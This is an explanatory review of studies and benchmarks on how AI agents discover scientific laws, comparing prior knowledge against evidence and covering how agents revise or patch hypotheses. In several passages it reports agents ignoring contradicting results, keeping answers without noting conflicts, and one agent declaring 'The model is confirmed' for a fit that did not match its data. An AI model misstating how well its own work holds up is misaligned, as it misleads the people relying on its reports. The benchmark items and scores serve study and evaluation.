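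Three of the four recovered gravity laws failed the prediction test. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the coefficients built up over several orbits. So an agent can give up the familiar law, find the right exponent, and still score worse on predictions than one that submits linear drag.

Chauhan's study has too few trials in familiar worlds to show that familiarity caused the agent's failures. When the paper appeared, 22 of the 60 planned trials had been graded, 20 in altered worlds and only 2 in familiar ones. The agent solved both familiar worlds, but two trials can't establish that it does better in familiar worlds than in the matching altered ones. The spring results, for instance, might mean only that the agent has difficulty fitting an oscillation. Chauhan therefore makes no causal claim. The agent was also given its observations, so the trials show how it drew conclusions but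 not how it would choose experiments.

Chauhan plans a more informative follow-up that would give agents increasing amounts of evidence about the same altered law, by lengthening the observed orbits or widening the range of spring movements. If agents began to recover the altered law only when the data favoured it by 1000 to 1, they would be acting as though they had started with odds of about 1000 to 1 against it.

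In *MaD Physics* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash models collected their own measurements and did worse overall with altered physics than with normal physics. Their familiarity with normal physics is a natural explanation, but the altered worlds may also have been harder. Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were inaccurate even with normal physics.

### What correct prior knowledge is worth

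*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies what the agent is told while keeping the physics the same. It turns 97 physics problems into simulated systems and gives the agent up to 100 experiments to find each system's equation. At the first level, the agent reads a description of the system and each variable's meaning and usual symbol. The second level removes the description, the third also removes the meanings, and the fourth also replaces the symbols with labels such as "var_1".

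The table gives the share of problems solved, with the average number of experiments in successful runs in brackets.

| What the agent is told | Gemini-2.5-flash | o4-mini | Claude-3.7-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% (10.6) | 63% (7.2) | 23% (7.5) |
| No description of the system | 49% (12.9) | 41% (12.6) | 21% (12.6) |
| Also no meanings of variables | 36% (15.5) | 32% (13.9) | 22% (12.0) |
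| Also no familiar symbols | 31% (20.6) | 28% (20.1) | 12% (10.9) |

These worlds obey real physics, so the agents' prior knowledge was correct. Losing access to it roughly halved their success. At the first level, an agent can in principle derive the equation without any experiments, so a high score is weak evidence of experimental skill. For systems with ten or more variables, Gemini-2.5-flash and o4-mini succeeded only at that level.

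Successful runs by Gemini-2.5-flash and o4-mini used two to three times as many experiments at the fourth level as at the first, a sensible response to knowing less. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering, increased its experiments much less. Even at the fourth level, successful runs used at most about a fifth of the budget.

Chen and colleagues also found problems that a model solved when given less information but failed when given more. The extra information may have led the model to a plausible but wrong formula. The result may also be due to chance, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

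### Data that made predictions worse

*BoxingGym* (2025) tests more directly whether an agent's own data improve its predictions. Its ten simulated environments follow models from actual research of, for example, how an infection spreads or how a person chooses between money now and more money later. The agent either is told what it is studying or receives only abstract instructions, for example that each result is "a tuple of three values". It makes predictions before running any experiments and again after running ten.

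These are the prediction errors for GPT-4o in five of the environments. An error of zero is as good as always guessing the average outcome, and negative values are better.

| Environment | With context, before → after | Without context, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of an infection | 0.54 → −1.06 | −0.31 → −1.04 |
| Falcon population | 1.95 → −0.57 | 1.30 → −0.65 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 → −0.31 | 0.75 → −0.42 |
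| Survival after surgery | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.32 → 0.27 |
| Money now or later | 0.32 → 0.87 | 0.96 → 1.04 |

In the first three environments, ten experiments turned poor predictions into fairly good ones, but in the choices about money, they made the predictions of an agent with context considerably worse. The paper's two possible explanations are that the model overfitted a few observations and that its prior knowledge interfered with learning. Overfitting seems more likely, since the agent's knowledge of how people treat money made its initial predictions better than they were without context, and its predictions then worsened as data came in. If so, the agent gave ten observations too much weight, which is the reverse of preferring a familiar law.

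Another environment gives a clearer example of an agent keeping an assumption despite the data. The agent measures a signal at different places to locate its hidden sources. In some runs, it assumed that the signal fades symmetrically around the origin and did not revise this assumption after further experiments.

The paper reports that, across six models, performance after ten experiments was often better without context. GPT-4o's results were more mixed. In the eight environments where it was tested with and without context, its final error was lower with context in four, higher in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

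In a second version of the agent, GPT-4o also wrote statistical models of its data. These tended to be too simple, often straight lines where the true relation was curved. One of its programs for the falcons, for example, modeled the logarithm of the population as a straight line over time, although the true curve is a cubic. With context and ten experiments, this version had an error of 0.04 on the falcons, compared with −0.57 for the plain one. The paper attributes the simple forms to limited data, which may also partly explain the choice of linear drag.

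All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *BoxingGym*, larger models outperformed smaller ones from the same family, so current flagship models would probably do better. The differences between conditions are therefore more useful than the absolute figures.

### Changing the evidence to see if the answer changes

An agent can get a correct answer from the data or from memory, and it is often impossible to tell which from a single run. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (October 2026) separated the two by editing the data. Their agents analysed existing biological datasets instead of running experiments in simulated worlds. The main results come from 18 multiple-choice questions about *single-cell* data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells.

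For each question, Zhang and Li prepared three edited versions of the data. In the first, they made harmless changes, such as shuffling the order of the cells. In the second, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. In the third, they reversed the evidence, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell, so that a different option became correct. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance. The same agent then answered the question using each version.

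They define *evidence-grounded accuracy* as the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or reports a lack of support when the evidence is removed, and switches to the new answer when the evidence points the other way.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
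| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy and 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. Without any data, they still answered 83% of the questions correctly. Harmless edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so the other changes in answers are not just random variation.

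In one run, the agent had to say which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent noticed that it was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left".

That example also points to a weakness in the measure. An agent that analyses the data to rule out every other option has used evidence, but the measure doesn't count this if the agent keeps its answer after the right gene disappears. Roughly one correct run in five fits this pattern, so the 41% figure probably understates how often the data mattered. The response to reversed evidence is a fairer test of whether agents favoured prior knowledge over the data. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

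Some of that 30% might be defensible. If a dataset shows a well-known gene active in the wrong type of cell, a mislabelled file is a more likely explanation than a biological discovery. Zhang and Li acknowledge this, but they found that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. A careful scientist who distrusted the data would mention the conflict. The agents also did only slightly better, at 67%, on reversals that looked biologically ordinary.

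The strongest evidence that prior knowledge was responsible comes from ten questions about genes in which Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless label, in both the question and the data. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but their accuracy with data barely changed. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but when the names were visible they often did not base their answers on it.

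Hiding names hurt the agents in PhysGym, where their prior knowledge was right, and helped them on the reversed datasets, where it was wrong, as the odds calculation would suggest. Hiding names isn't a complete remedy. The agent in Synthetic Universes saw only neutral names and still submitted linear drag, apparently because it could recognise a slowing object without the label.

A supervisor who can't hide the names could ask the agent whether the data support its answer. When the evidence was reversed, agents reported full support in 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they switched.

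In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) found a similar pattern in models given videos. They simulated moving objects and, in some videos, altered a factor such as the direction of gravity or the bounciness of a ball. The model had to pick the altered factor from a list that always included "no alteration". Qwen3.8-27B recognised normal physics much more often than altered physics. For the altered videos, it most often chose "no alteration", even when that option was moved to another place in the list.

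These models answered questions about videos and did not choose experiments. They may also have fallen back on the familiar answer because they couldn't see the motion clearly, rather than because they preferred it. Better use of the video goes with better answers. Across all the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37% from the text alone, 44% with the frames shuffled and 56% with the frames in order.

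### An ignored anomaly and a false one

In LongChang, Gemini-3.7-Flash saw the red ball restart but ignored it and carried on with its planned tests. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-6-Astra investigated the restart in a run with the same prompt and starting positions.

In ordinary physics, a ball at rest on a level floor doesn't start moving by itself. Unless something had touched the ball, its restart was far more probable under almost any altered law that includes a hidden push, so even an agent that favored ordinary physics at odds of 1000 to 1 should have stopped to check. Gemini only had to wait and see if the ball would start moving again, which didn't require concluding that the laws were different.

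*Evidence non-uptake* means obtaining a result and then continuing without using it. The April 2026 study covered in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* found it in 68% of agents' traces.

Agents also make the opposite error and report anomalies where the familiar laws hold. LongChang tests for this with a scene that has ordinary physics. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this scene, or 13 of 36 if each of the twelve agents explored it three times. Some reports claimed that laws had been altered, and others gave unsupported explanations of ordinary events, such as DeepSeek-Flash's claim that grey tiles have less friction. A difference in starting speed explained that result just as well, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the agent should have kept its original view of the floor.

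All three reports from GLM-5.3 and all three from Kimi-K3 failed this check. Five agents had no report rejected, but that doesn't always show good judgment. Gemini-3.7-Flash, one of the five, explores for eleven turns and ignores a ball that restarts by itself, so it is unlikely to report many laws that don't exist. GPT-6-Astra is the only one of the five that also made discoveries in the altered scenes. Telling agents to distrust familiar physics might help Gemini-3.7-Flash with the restarting ball, but it could easily lead GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 to report even more laws that don't exist.

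## Keeping or patching a hypothesis that the data have rejected

When a result contradicts an agent's law, the agent can keep the law and explain the result away, patch the law until it fits, or replace it. Suppose an agent in the altered gravity world believes Newton's inverse-square law and has measured a force of 1 at distance 1. It expects 0.25 at distance 2 but measures 0.354. It could keep the law by blaming the instrument. It could add a term, since 0.586/r² + 0.414/r matches both measurements. Or it could replace the law by trying other exponents, which would lead it to the true law, 1/r^1.5.

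The patched law agrees with the true one at the two distances the agent has tried and nowhere else.

| Distance | True force | Patched law | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 62.7 | +98% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.140 | +12% |
| 10 | 0.0316 | 0.0473 | +50% |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0042 | +320% |

Patching isn't always a mistake. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by adding an unseen planet to Newton's theory, and astronomers found Neptune very near the predicted position. He later proposed another planet to explain the orbit of Mercury, but nobody ever found it, and a new theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Both patches fitted the observations that had prompted them, so only new observations could show which was right. One accurate measurement at distance 4 would be enough to test the agent's patch.

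### Turning runs into graphs

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied how agents treat evidence against their hypotheses. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four of the domains, the agent mostly carries out a known procedure: it simulates molecules, models a catalyst surface, trains a program to predict a material's properties, or operates an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes.

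The other three resemble hidden-law worlds, although the agent has to identify a hidden object instead of a law. The agent has to work out the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution from chemical tests, or a network of resistors from the resistance between pairs of points.

The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in two scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and requests as a single text. In the other, it sends requests in a structured format.

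To study the agents' reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the records, or *traces*, of 626 ReAct runs into graphs, one per run. The points of each graph are hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgments about the evidence, and commitments to an answer. Arrows connect a hypothesis to its test, a test to the evidence it produced, and evidence to whatever it informs or contradicts. An update is an arrow from a hypothesis to its revised version. A program then searched the graphs for patterns such as evidence non-uptake, in which no arrow leads from a piece of evidence to anything else.

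In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but soon afterwards submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors. The graph of the run has an arrow marking the contradiction but none leading to a revised hypothesis.

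The table gives the share of traces that contain each pattern.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake: a result goes unused | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim: a hypothesis has no test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Beliefs never updated in the whole run | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| *Refutation-driven revision*: a contradicting result leads to a new hypothesis | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
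| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The agents adapted little to the kind of task. In the three domains that depend on testing hypotheses, 60% of traces still contained unused evidence and 63% contained an untested claim. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically, and that the results therefore lack justification.

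### What the percentages measure

The 68% figure is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent obtained 20 results and had a 5% chance of neglecting each, 64% of its traces would contain an unused result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, may have the highest rate because it tends to make the most tool calls.

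The labelling rules also count every tool output as evidence, apparently even a message that a file was saved. An agent has little reason to refer to such a message again, which may help explain why unused evidence was most common (82%) in the procedural domains.

The 71% of traces with no update are more worrying, since a longer run gives an agent more chances to revise, though some of those agents had nothing to revise because their first hypothesis was right. A more useful measure is how often agents revised after a result contradicted them, which the published figures allow us to estimate roughly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41% of traces contain a refutation-driven revision and 23% contain a contradiction that the agent left unresolved. Of the traces with one or the other, at least 64% therefore include a revision, and the share would be higher if some traces contain both. The same calculation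 gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-OSS-120B. These estimates are generous in that an agent that revised one hypothesis and kept another despite a contradiction still counts as having revised. Even so, revision after a contradiction appears to be much more common than the 26% figure suggests.

A model may also change its mind without writing it down. Ríos-García and colleagues present one GPT-4o run as an example of beliefs that never change. While setting up a simulation, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a data file, which caused an error. But in their excerpt, it runs the simulation a few attempts later with a file inside that folder. It had evidently corrected the mistake in its actions, but the graph has no arrow for the correction.

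Because a model did the labelling, three experts checked its labels on 25 of the traces. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.067 between the experts. It was low because they marked nearly every label as correct, which put the agreement expected by chance at about 92%. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted kappa of 0.853, which assumes chance agreement of 50%. The low kappa means that the experts seldom picked out the same errors, but it doesn't mean that the labels are bad.

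Missing arrows are a bigger problem, because the agreement figures cover only labels that the model assigned, while unused evidence and untested claims are identified by the absence of arrows. The labelling model was prompted to omit uncertain arrows, and each omission can make evidence look ignored, so the labelling probably overstates these failures.

The appendix also gives conflicting figures without explaining the difference. One passage puts refutation-driven revision at 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, while the detailed results give the 41% and 21% above.

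Some individual cases are convincing regardless of the exact rates. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right answer. It wrote that it would look through the list, then simulated a molecule with 16 carbon atoms, although every molecule on the list had 18.

### Scaffolds and borrowed reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated how much an agent's success depends on the model and how much on the scaffold. They first gave each model questions about the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires. From the answers they estimated its ability θ, using the formula

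P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

They infer that better scaffolds alone can't fix the failures. That goes further than their evidence supports, because they compared only two simple scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model formats its requests. EpiCompass, a scaffold that records each hypothesis and its evidence, raised NewtonBench scores by about 6 to 15 points. The variance shares also measure task success, not how often agents revised their hypotheses.

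In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of an earlier run. They chose tasks that an agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They copied either the first one or two steps of a run or all but the last one or two, repeated its tool calls, and let a new agent continue as if it had taken those steps itself. One or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate when agents were predicting material properties. In identifying molecules or ions and in planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, by which point most of the work was done.

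Steps from failed runs are more informative about revision. When agents inherited nearly all the steps of a failed run, they succeeded at most 12% of the time at identifying a molecule or ions, but at least 40% of the time at predicting material properties. This suggests that agents find it hard to abandon a mistaken line of thought late in an investigation. In the ion tasks, they may also have had too little sample left, since the supply is limited and the failed run had already used some of it.

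### Lower training error, worse law

Unsatz records the laws that agents submit, so their revisions can be judged without labelling their thoughts. For each proposed law, the fitter gives the agent one overall number, the *training error*, which is the average of ((predicted − measured)/s)² over all the agent's experiments, where s is the typical size of the signal. The fitter could always set a new term's coefficient to zero, so adding a term can't raise the lowest achievable training error, and a patched law never looks worse than the original.

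Ji and colleagues describe an ecology world in which DeepSeek v4.1 Flash submitted four laws. It fitted the first and last to the same eight experiments. The first failed the held-out tests with an error of 0.29. The last had a training error 76% lower than the first, but its error on the held-out tests was 126.

The equation for the second population, b, explains the jump. The first law contained the term −0.054b³, which shrinks any population that gets too large. The last law replaced it with a term in b² whose strength depends on the nutrient feed. At the lowest feed rate, the equation became

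db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b².

Under this law, the population shrinks below b = 0.97 and grows without limit above it. DeepSeek's experiments at this feed rate never reached 0.97, so the law fitted them well. In one held-out test, the population started at 7.3, above the threshold of 1.8 for that test's feed rate, and the predicted value exploded.

These revisions were patches that left the basic error in place. The world's populations depend on hidden resources, and none of DeepSeek's four laws included any. The last law instead added three coefficients to describe a third instrument, which showed only a delayed copy of b. The training error includes every signal a law predicts, but the final score excludes such copies, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from fitting the copy.

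Agents submitted more than one law in 510 of the 720 investigations, and in 235 of these (46%) the final law predicted worse than an earlier one. If revising had no effect on quality, the final law would be worse than an earlier one half the time with two laws and three-quarters of the time with four. Revision did somewhat better than chance, but by less than one would hope, given that the agents were often collecting more data.

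To see whether training error was misleading the agents, Ji and colleagues examined 48 cases in which an agent had fitted both its worse final law and its better earlier one to the same data. In 35 of them, the final law had the lower training error, so the error the agent saw had improved even though the law had got worse. Ji and colleagues selected these cases because the revision had failed, so the result doesn't show that lowering the training error usually does harm.

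These steps backwards replaced a passing law with a failing one in only 7 of 720 investigations, mostly because few of the earlier laws would have passed. But many failing laws also fitted the agent's own experiments well. Of 321 final laws that ran properly but failed in worlds without built-in randomness, 163 had a root training error below 0.1.

Ji and colleagues recommend testing a law under conditions where it could fail, rather than those the agent used to fit it. DeepSeek could have started a run with a larger population, within the allowed range, and checked whether it grew as predicted.

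In another ecology world, GPT-6 Astra fitted one-resource and two-resource laws side by side, which made it harder to mistake a patch for progress. An agent that fits only one law to each new run learns how well that law can be adjusted to match the run, but not whether another law would match it better. Astra ran 32 fits before its only submission, which passed with an error of 0.091 against a limit of 0.1. The submitted law was still wrong about which population depletes which resource.

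Astra's final law was worse than one it had submitted earlier in 10 of its 80 investigations, compared with 34 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 39 for Kimi K3. These counts are weak evidence of how well each agent revises, because an agent that submits only once has no earlier law to compare with its final one.

In a spectroscopy world, two agents kept a law that the data had plainly rejected. Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek all failed to link the experimental settings to the variables in their programs, so their predictions were the same whatever the settings. Claude tried a minimal example, found the omission, and cut its training error from 0.835 to 0.014. Kimi and DeepSeek blamed the fitting instead. Kimi submitted a constant prediction of 0.034 for measurements that ranged from 0.031 to 0.197, and wrote "The model is confirmed." DeepSeek submitted a law that predicted zero everywhere.

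### Better predictions without a better explanation

GPT-5.5's results in DiscoverPhysics may reflect the same habit of refining a law without rethinking it. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that the model settles on a law early, because rounds beyond the fourth improved its predictions but not its explanations. GPT-5.5 also tended to choose flexible equations, which can fit many kinds of motion without having the right form.

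With all 16 rounds, GPT-5.5's typical prediction error was about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's, but their average explanation scores (0.59 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for Opus) differed by less than the margin of error. The evidence for early settling therefore comes from the trend over rounds, not the final scores.

The trend has other possible causes. GPT-5.5 may have plateaued because it explained the worlds it could understand within four rounds and never thought of the right kind of law for the rest. In that case, it would be running out of ideas more than ignoring a refutation. The models also ran at different default reasoning efforts, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus.

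### Making the agent record its revisions

Takahara and Mizoguchi (July 2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, tried to build revision into the scaffold. Their *Hypothesis Evolution Protocol* gives the agent a permanent register where it enters each hypothesis with a prediction and a *belief*, the probability it assigns to the hypothesis. The agent can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and if the evidence is a computation, it must first certify that the result is trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8 or refuted once it falls to 0.2, or it can shelve the hypothesis with a stated reason. It can also refine a hypothesis or merge several, but only if they already have evidence or a verdict.

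The protocol was tested with GPT-5.5 on three questions about materials. The agent had to find out which crystal structures a particular machine-learned model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable in a family of compounds, and why. The predictions can be computed, but there was no answer key for the reasons behind them.

On one question, the agent gave a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on the electrons of certain metal atoms, and the evidence lowered it to 0.14. The agent then patched the explanation and gave the new version a probability of 0.58, but testing lowered that to 0.18. It gave up the patch and turned to a different part of the crystal, which contributed to its final rule. The register records the whole sequence.

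Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that plans, acts and replans, running each three times on the same model. The planning agent used 83% of its steps for tests and none for updating beliefs, while the agent with the protocol regularly updated its beliefs from evidence. That difference is partly built in, because the protocol supplies a tool for updating beliefs and the analysis counts its use. The comparison also doesn't cover whether the agents' final rules were right. EpiCompass provides better evidence that keeping such records can help, because its effect appears in scores against known laws.

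The protocol can't make an agent test its favourite hypotheses severely. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. Merged hypotheses started at an average probability of 0.81, already above the threshold for support.

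The agent also chooses the probabilities itself. In one case it raised a hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. By Bayes' rule, this increase is correct only if the two results together were about six times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false, and the protocol cannot check whether they were. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent auditor.

Weaker models made less use of the protocol. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and resolved them all, while GPT-4.1 proposed 4.0. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any hypothesis, which is the evidence non-uptake that the system was designed to prevent.

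### When the simulator itself is wrong

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) studies agents that can't repair the law they are using. The agent has to measure the thermal properties of a simulated plate by heating it and fitting a simulator to the temperatures. It is given one experiment, can design four more, and reports each property as a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator it fits omits some of the plate's physics, and the agent has no correct alternative. For example, the plate might contain a glued joint or conduct heat better as it warms up.

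Fitting the properties then patches the hypothesis. In one example, the plate has a hidden joint that slows the heat. The simulator has no joint, so the best fit underestimates the material's conductivity by 12%. The fitted curve looks nearly perfect, although the remaining errors follow a pattern and reach about 25 times the size of the noise.

Weston and colleagues tested nine models in November 2026, with three runs per task. The table gives results for the tasks with missing physics. A *low-power experiment* heats the plate at no more than half the initial power.

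| Model and reasoning effort | Ranges that contain the truth | Names the missing physics | Runs a low-power experiment | Bases its answer on one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 93% | 93% | 18% | 99% |

The other models' ranges contained the true value 20% to 56% of the time. Every model did well when nothing was wrong with the simulator, so the failures were specific to missing physics.

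Astra and Fable succeeded by finding conditions in which the wrong simulator was nearly right. In one task, the conductivity rose with temperature, and its true value at room temperature was 0.70. Opus heated the plate strongly every time and reported 1.2 (range 0.80 to 1.75). Astra added experiments that hardly changed the temperature and reported 0.70 (range 0.68 to 0.72). Opus could have come close with the data it had, because extrapolating its two fits to zero heating gives 0.71.

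Agents that noticed the problem did not always fix it. When Opus named the missing physics, its ranges still contained the truth only 77% of the time, while Astra's did so 82% of the time even when it did not name the cause. Astra and the current Claude models also predicted a further measurement within their stated range in every one of these runs, even when they got the material's properties wrong.

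Weston and colleagues then added advice to the prompt for the three Claude 5.5 models. Advising them to widen their ranges to allow for errors in the simulator made no difference. Describing Astra's strategy brought their estimates closer to the truth and improved a combined score for accuracy and honest uncertainty by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. But the models also narrowed their ranges, so the share of ranges containing the truth rose by at most 7 percentage points. Instructions that encouraged falsification had helped more in the 2-4-6 task, where following them only meant proposing a different triple. In Weston and colleagues' experiments, the advice worked best when it called for a single action, such as heating gently. It did not help with a glued joint, which the agent has to locate by comparing temperatures at different depths.

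More reasoning helped Opus much more than advice did. At maximum effort it wrote about 22 times as much text and did nearly as well as Astra did at its default setting. It still rarely ran low-power experiments, and instead chose which existing data to rely on.

Extended reasoning did not detectably improve the combined score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that revised most often in Ríos-García and colleagues' study. Its ranges contained the truth 39% of the time without extended reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 99% for Fable 5.2. Stating an accurate range is different from revising a hypothesis, but the gap is large enough that the rates from the older study probably understate how well the best current agents respond to contrary evidence.

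## Whether poor experiments or poor inference cause the failed discoveries

An agent that submits a wrong law may have lacked the data to find the right one, or it may have had enough data and drawn the wrong conclusion. Better experiments won't help in the second case. Ji and colleagues conclude that most failures in Unsatz come from poor inference, while Wiemann and colleagues blame most failures in DiscoverPhysics on too little experimentation.

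### Fitting the true law to a failed agent's data

To separate the two causes, Ji and colleagues worked out what would have happened if each failed agent had thought of the right structure.

1. They took all the experiments the agent had bought by its final submission.
2. They took the world's true law and erased the values of its coefficients, which left only the structure.
3. They had the usual fitter estimate the coefficients from the agent's data, starting from six random guesses.
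4. They ran the fitted law on the held-out tests.
5. They also tried a fit that started from the true coefficients.

The last step is there because a fitter can get stuck. It improves a guess through small changes, so it may stop at values that no small change improves, even though much better values exist elsewhere.

| The true structure, fitted to the agent's data | 490 failed runs | 230 solved runs |
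|---|---|---|
| Passes from random guesses | 268 (55%) | 140 (61%) |
| Passes only from the true coefficients | 180 (37%) | 84 (37%) |
| Data do not determine the coefficients | 42 (9%) | 6 (3%) |

In 268 failed runs, the agent only had to write down the true structure to pass. In another 180, the data were sufficient to determine the coefficients, but the fitter needed a good first guess to find them. Agents can supply a guess, so a skilled investigator might still have succeeded. The data were insufficient in only 42 runs.

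The solved runs are a useful comparison. If poor data were the main reason for failure, the data from failed runs should look much worse than the data from solved ones, and they look only slightly worse. (The comparison is a little unfair, since more of the solved runs come from easy worlds.)

Some agents may have proposed a good structure but failed because the fitter didn't find parameter values that worked. To check, Ji and colleagues refitted 248 failing laws with four times as many starting guesses and more steps from each, and none passed. The check could still have missed some good structures, because on well-designed data from 40 worlds, the extra effort raised the number of true structures that passed only from 24 to 26.

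### Exchanging laws and data

A second test uses structures that agents found. In the worlds that GPT 6 Astra solved, Ji and colleagues fitted Astra's structure to the data from each agent that failed there. They also fitted the failed agents' structures to Astra's data, and they repeated the first fit with Claude Fable 5.1's structures. The fitter could start from the coefficients submitted with each structure.

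| Structure | Data | Passes | Passes from random guesses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra's | Failed agents' | 193 of 210 | 136 of 210 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's | Failed agents' | 123 of 132 | 59 of 132 |
| Failed agents' | GPT 6 Astra's | 11 of 197 | 7 of 197 |

Nearly every failed run passed when given a better structure, but very few passed when given better data. This was true even for Claude, the second-best agent. In the twelve worlds that Astra solved and Claude didn't, Astra's structure always passed with Claude's data, while Claude's structure passed with Astra's data in only two.

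### Laws that the data cannot tell apart

Both tests supply the correct structure, whereas the agent had to distinguish it from the alternatives, which can take more data than fitting it.

For example, suppose one part of a network influences another by k·tanh(d), where d is the difference between their values and the true k is 1. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, and it then levels off at 1. An agent measures the influence at four small differences, with a random error of 0.005 in each reading, and fits a straight line.

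| Difference d | True influence, tanh(d) | Fitted line, 0.99d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (measured) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 (measured) | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 0.15 (measured) | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| 0.20 (measured) | 0.197 | 0.198 |
| 1 (not measured) | 0.762 | 0.990 |
| 2 (not measured) | 0.964 | 1.981 |

At the measured points, the two laws differ by less than a fifth of the random error. The four readings together typically favour the true law by only about 1.02 to 1, so the agent has no reason to give up the simpler line. At a difference of 2, the line predicts twice the true influence.

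The refitting test attributes this failure to the wrong cause. The agent's mistake was that it never measured a large difference. A single reading at a difference of 1 would have separated the laws by more than forty times the random error. But fitting k·tanh(d) to the same four readings gives k to within about 2%, so the fitted law also predicts the influence at a difference of 2 to within about 2%. The fitted law therefore passes the test, and the evaluator concludes that the data were sufficient and the agent chose the wrong structure.

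Unsatz contains a world much like this, a network of twelve nodes. GPT 6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all sixteen links between the nodes. Astra described the links with tanh and solved the world with an error of 0.094. DeepSeek tried one law whose links level off but went back to straight lines and ended with an error of 0.97. Ordinary runs in this world start every node between −0.2 and 0.2, where a line nearly matches tanh. The agents could also run probes that start nodes as far out as −0.7 and 0.7. At the largest starting difference between two nodes, 1.4, a line overshoots tanh by 58%. An experiment that separates the laws was therefore available, but the refitting test can't show whether DeepSeek's data contained enough evidence to reject the line.

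Comparing each agent's law with the agent's own data is a more direct check. In worlds without built-in randomness, about half of the failing laws (163 of 321) fit that data, and some of those agents may have been in the same position as the agent with the straight line. The other 158 laws had a root training error of at least 0.1, which is usually well above the instrument noise, so most of those agents could probably have seen that something was wrong.

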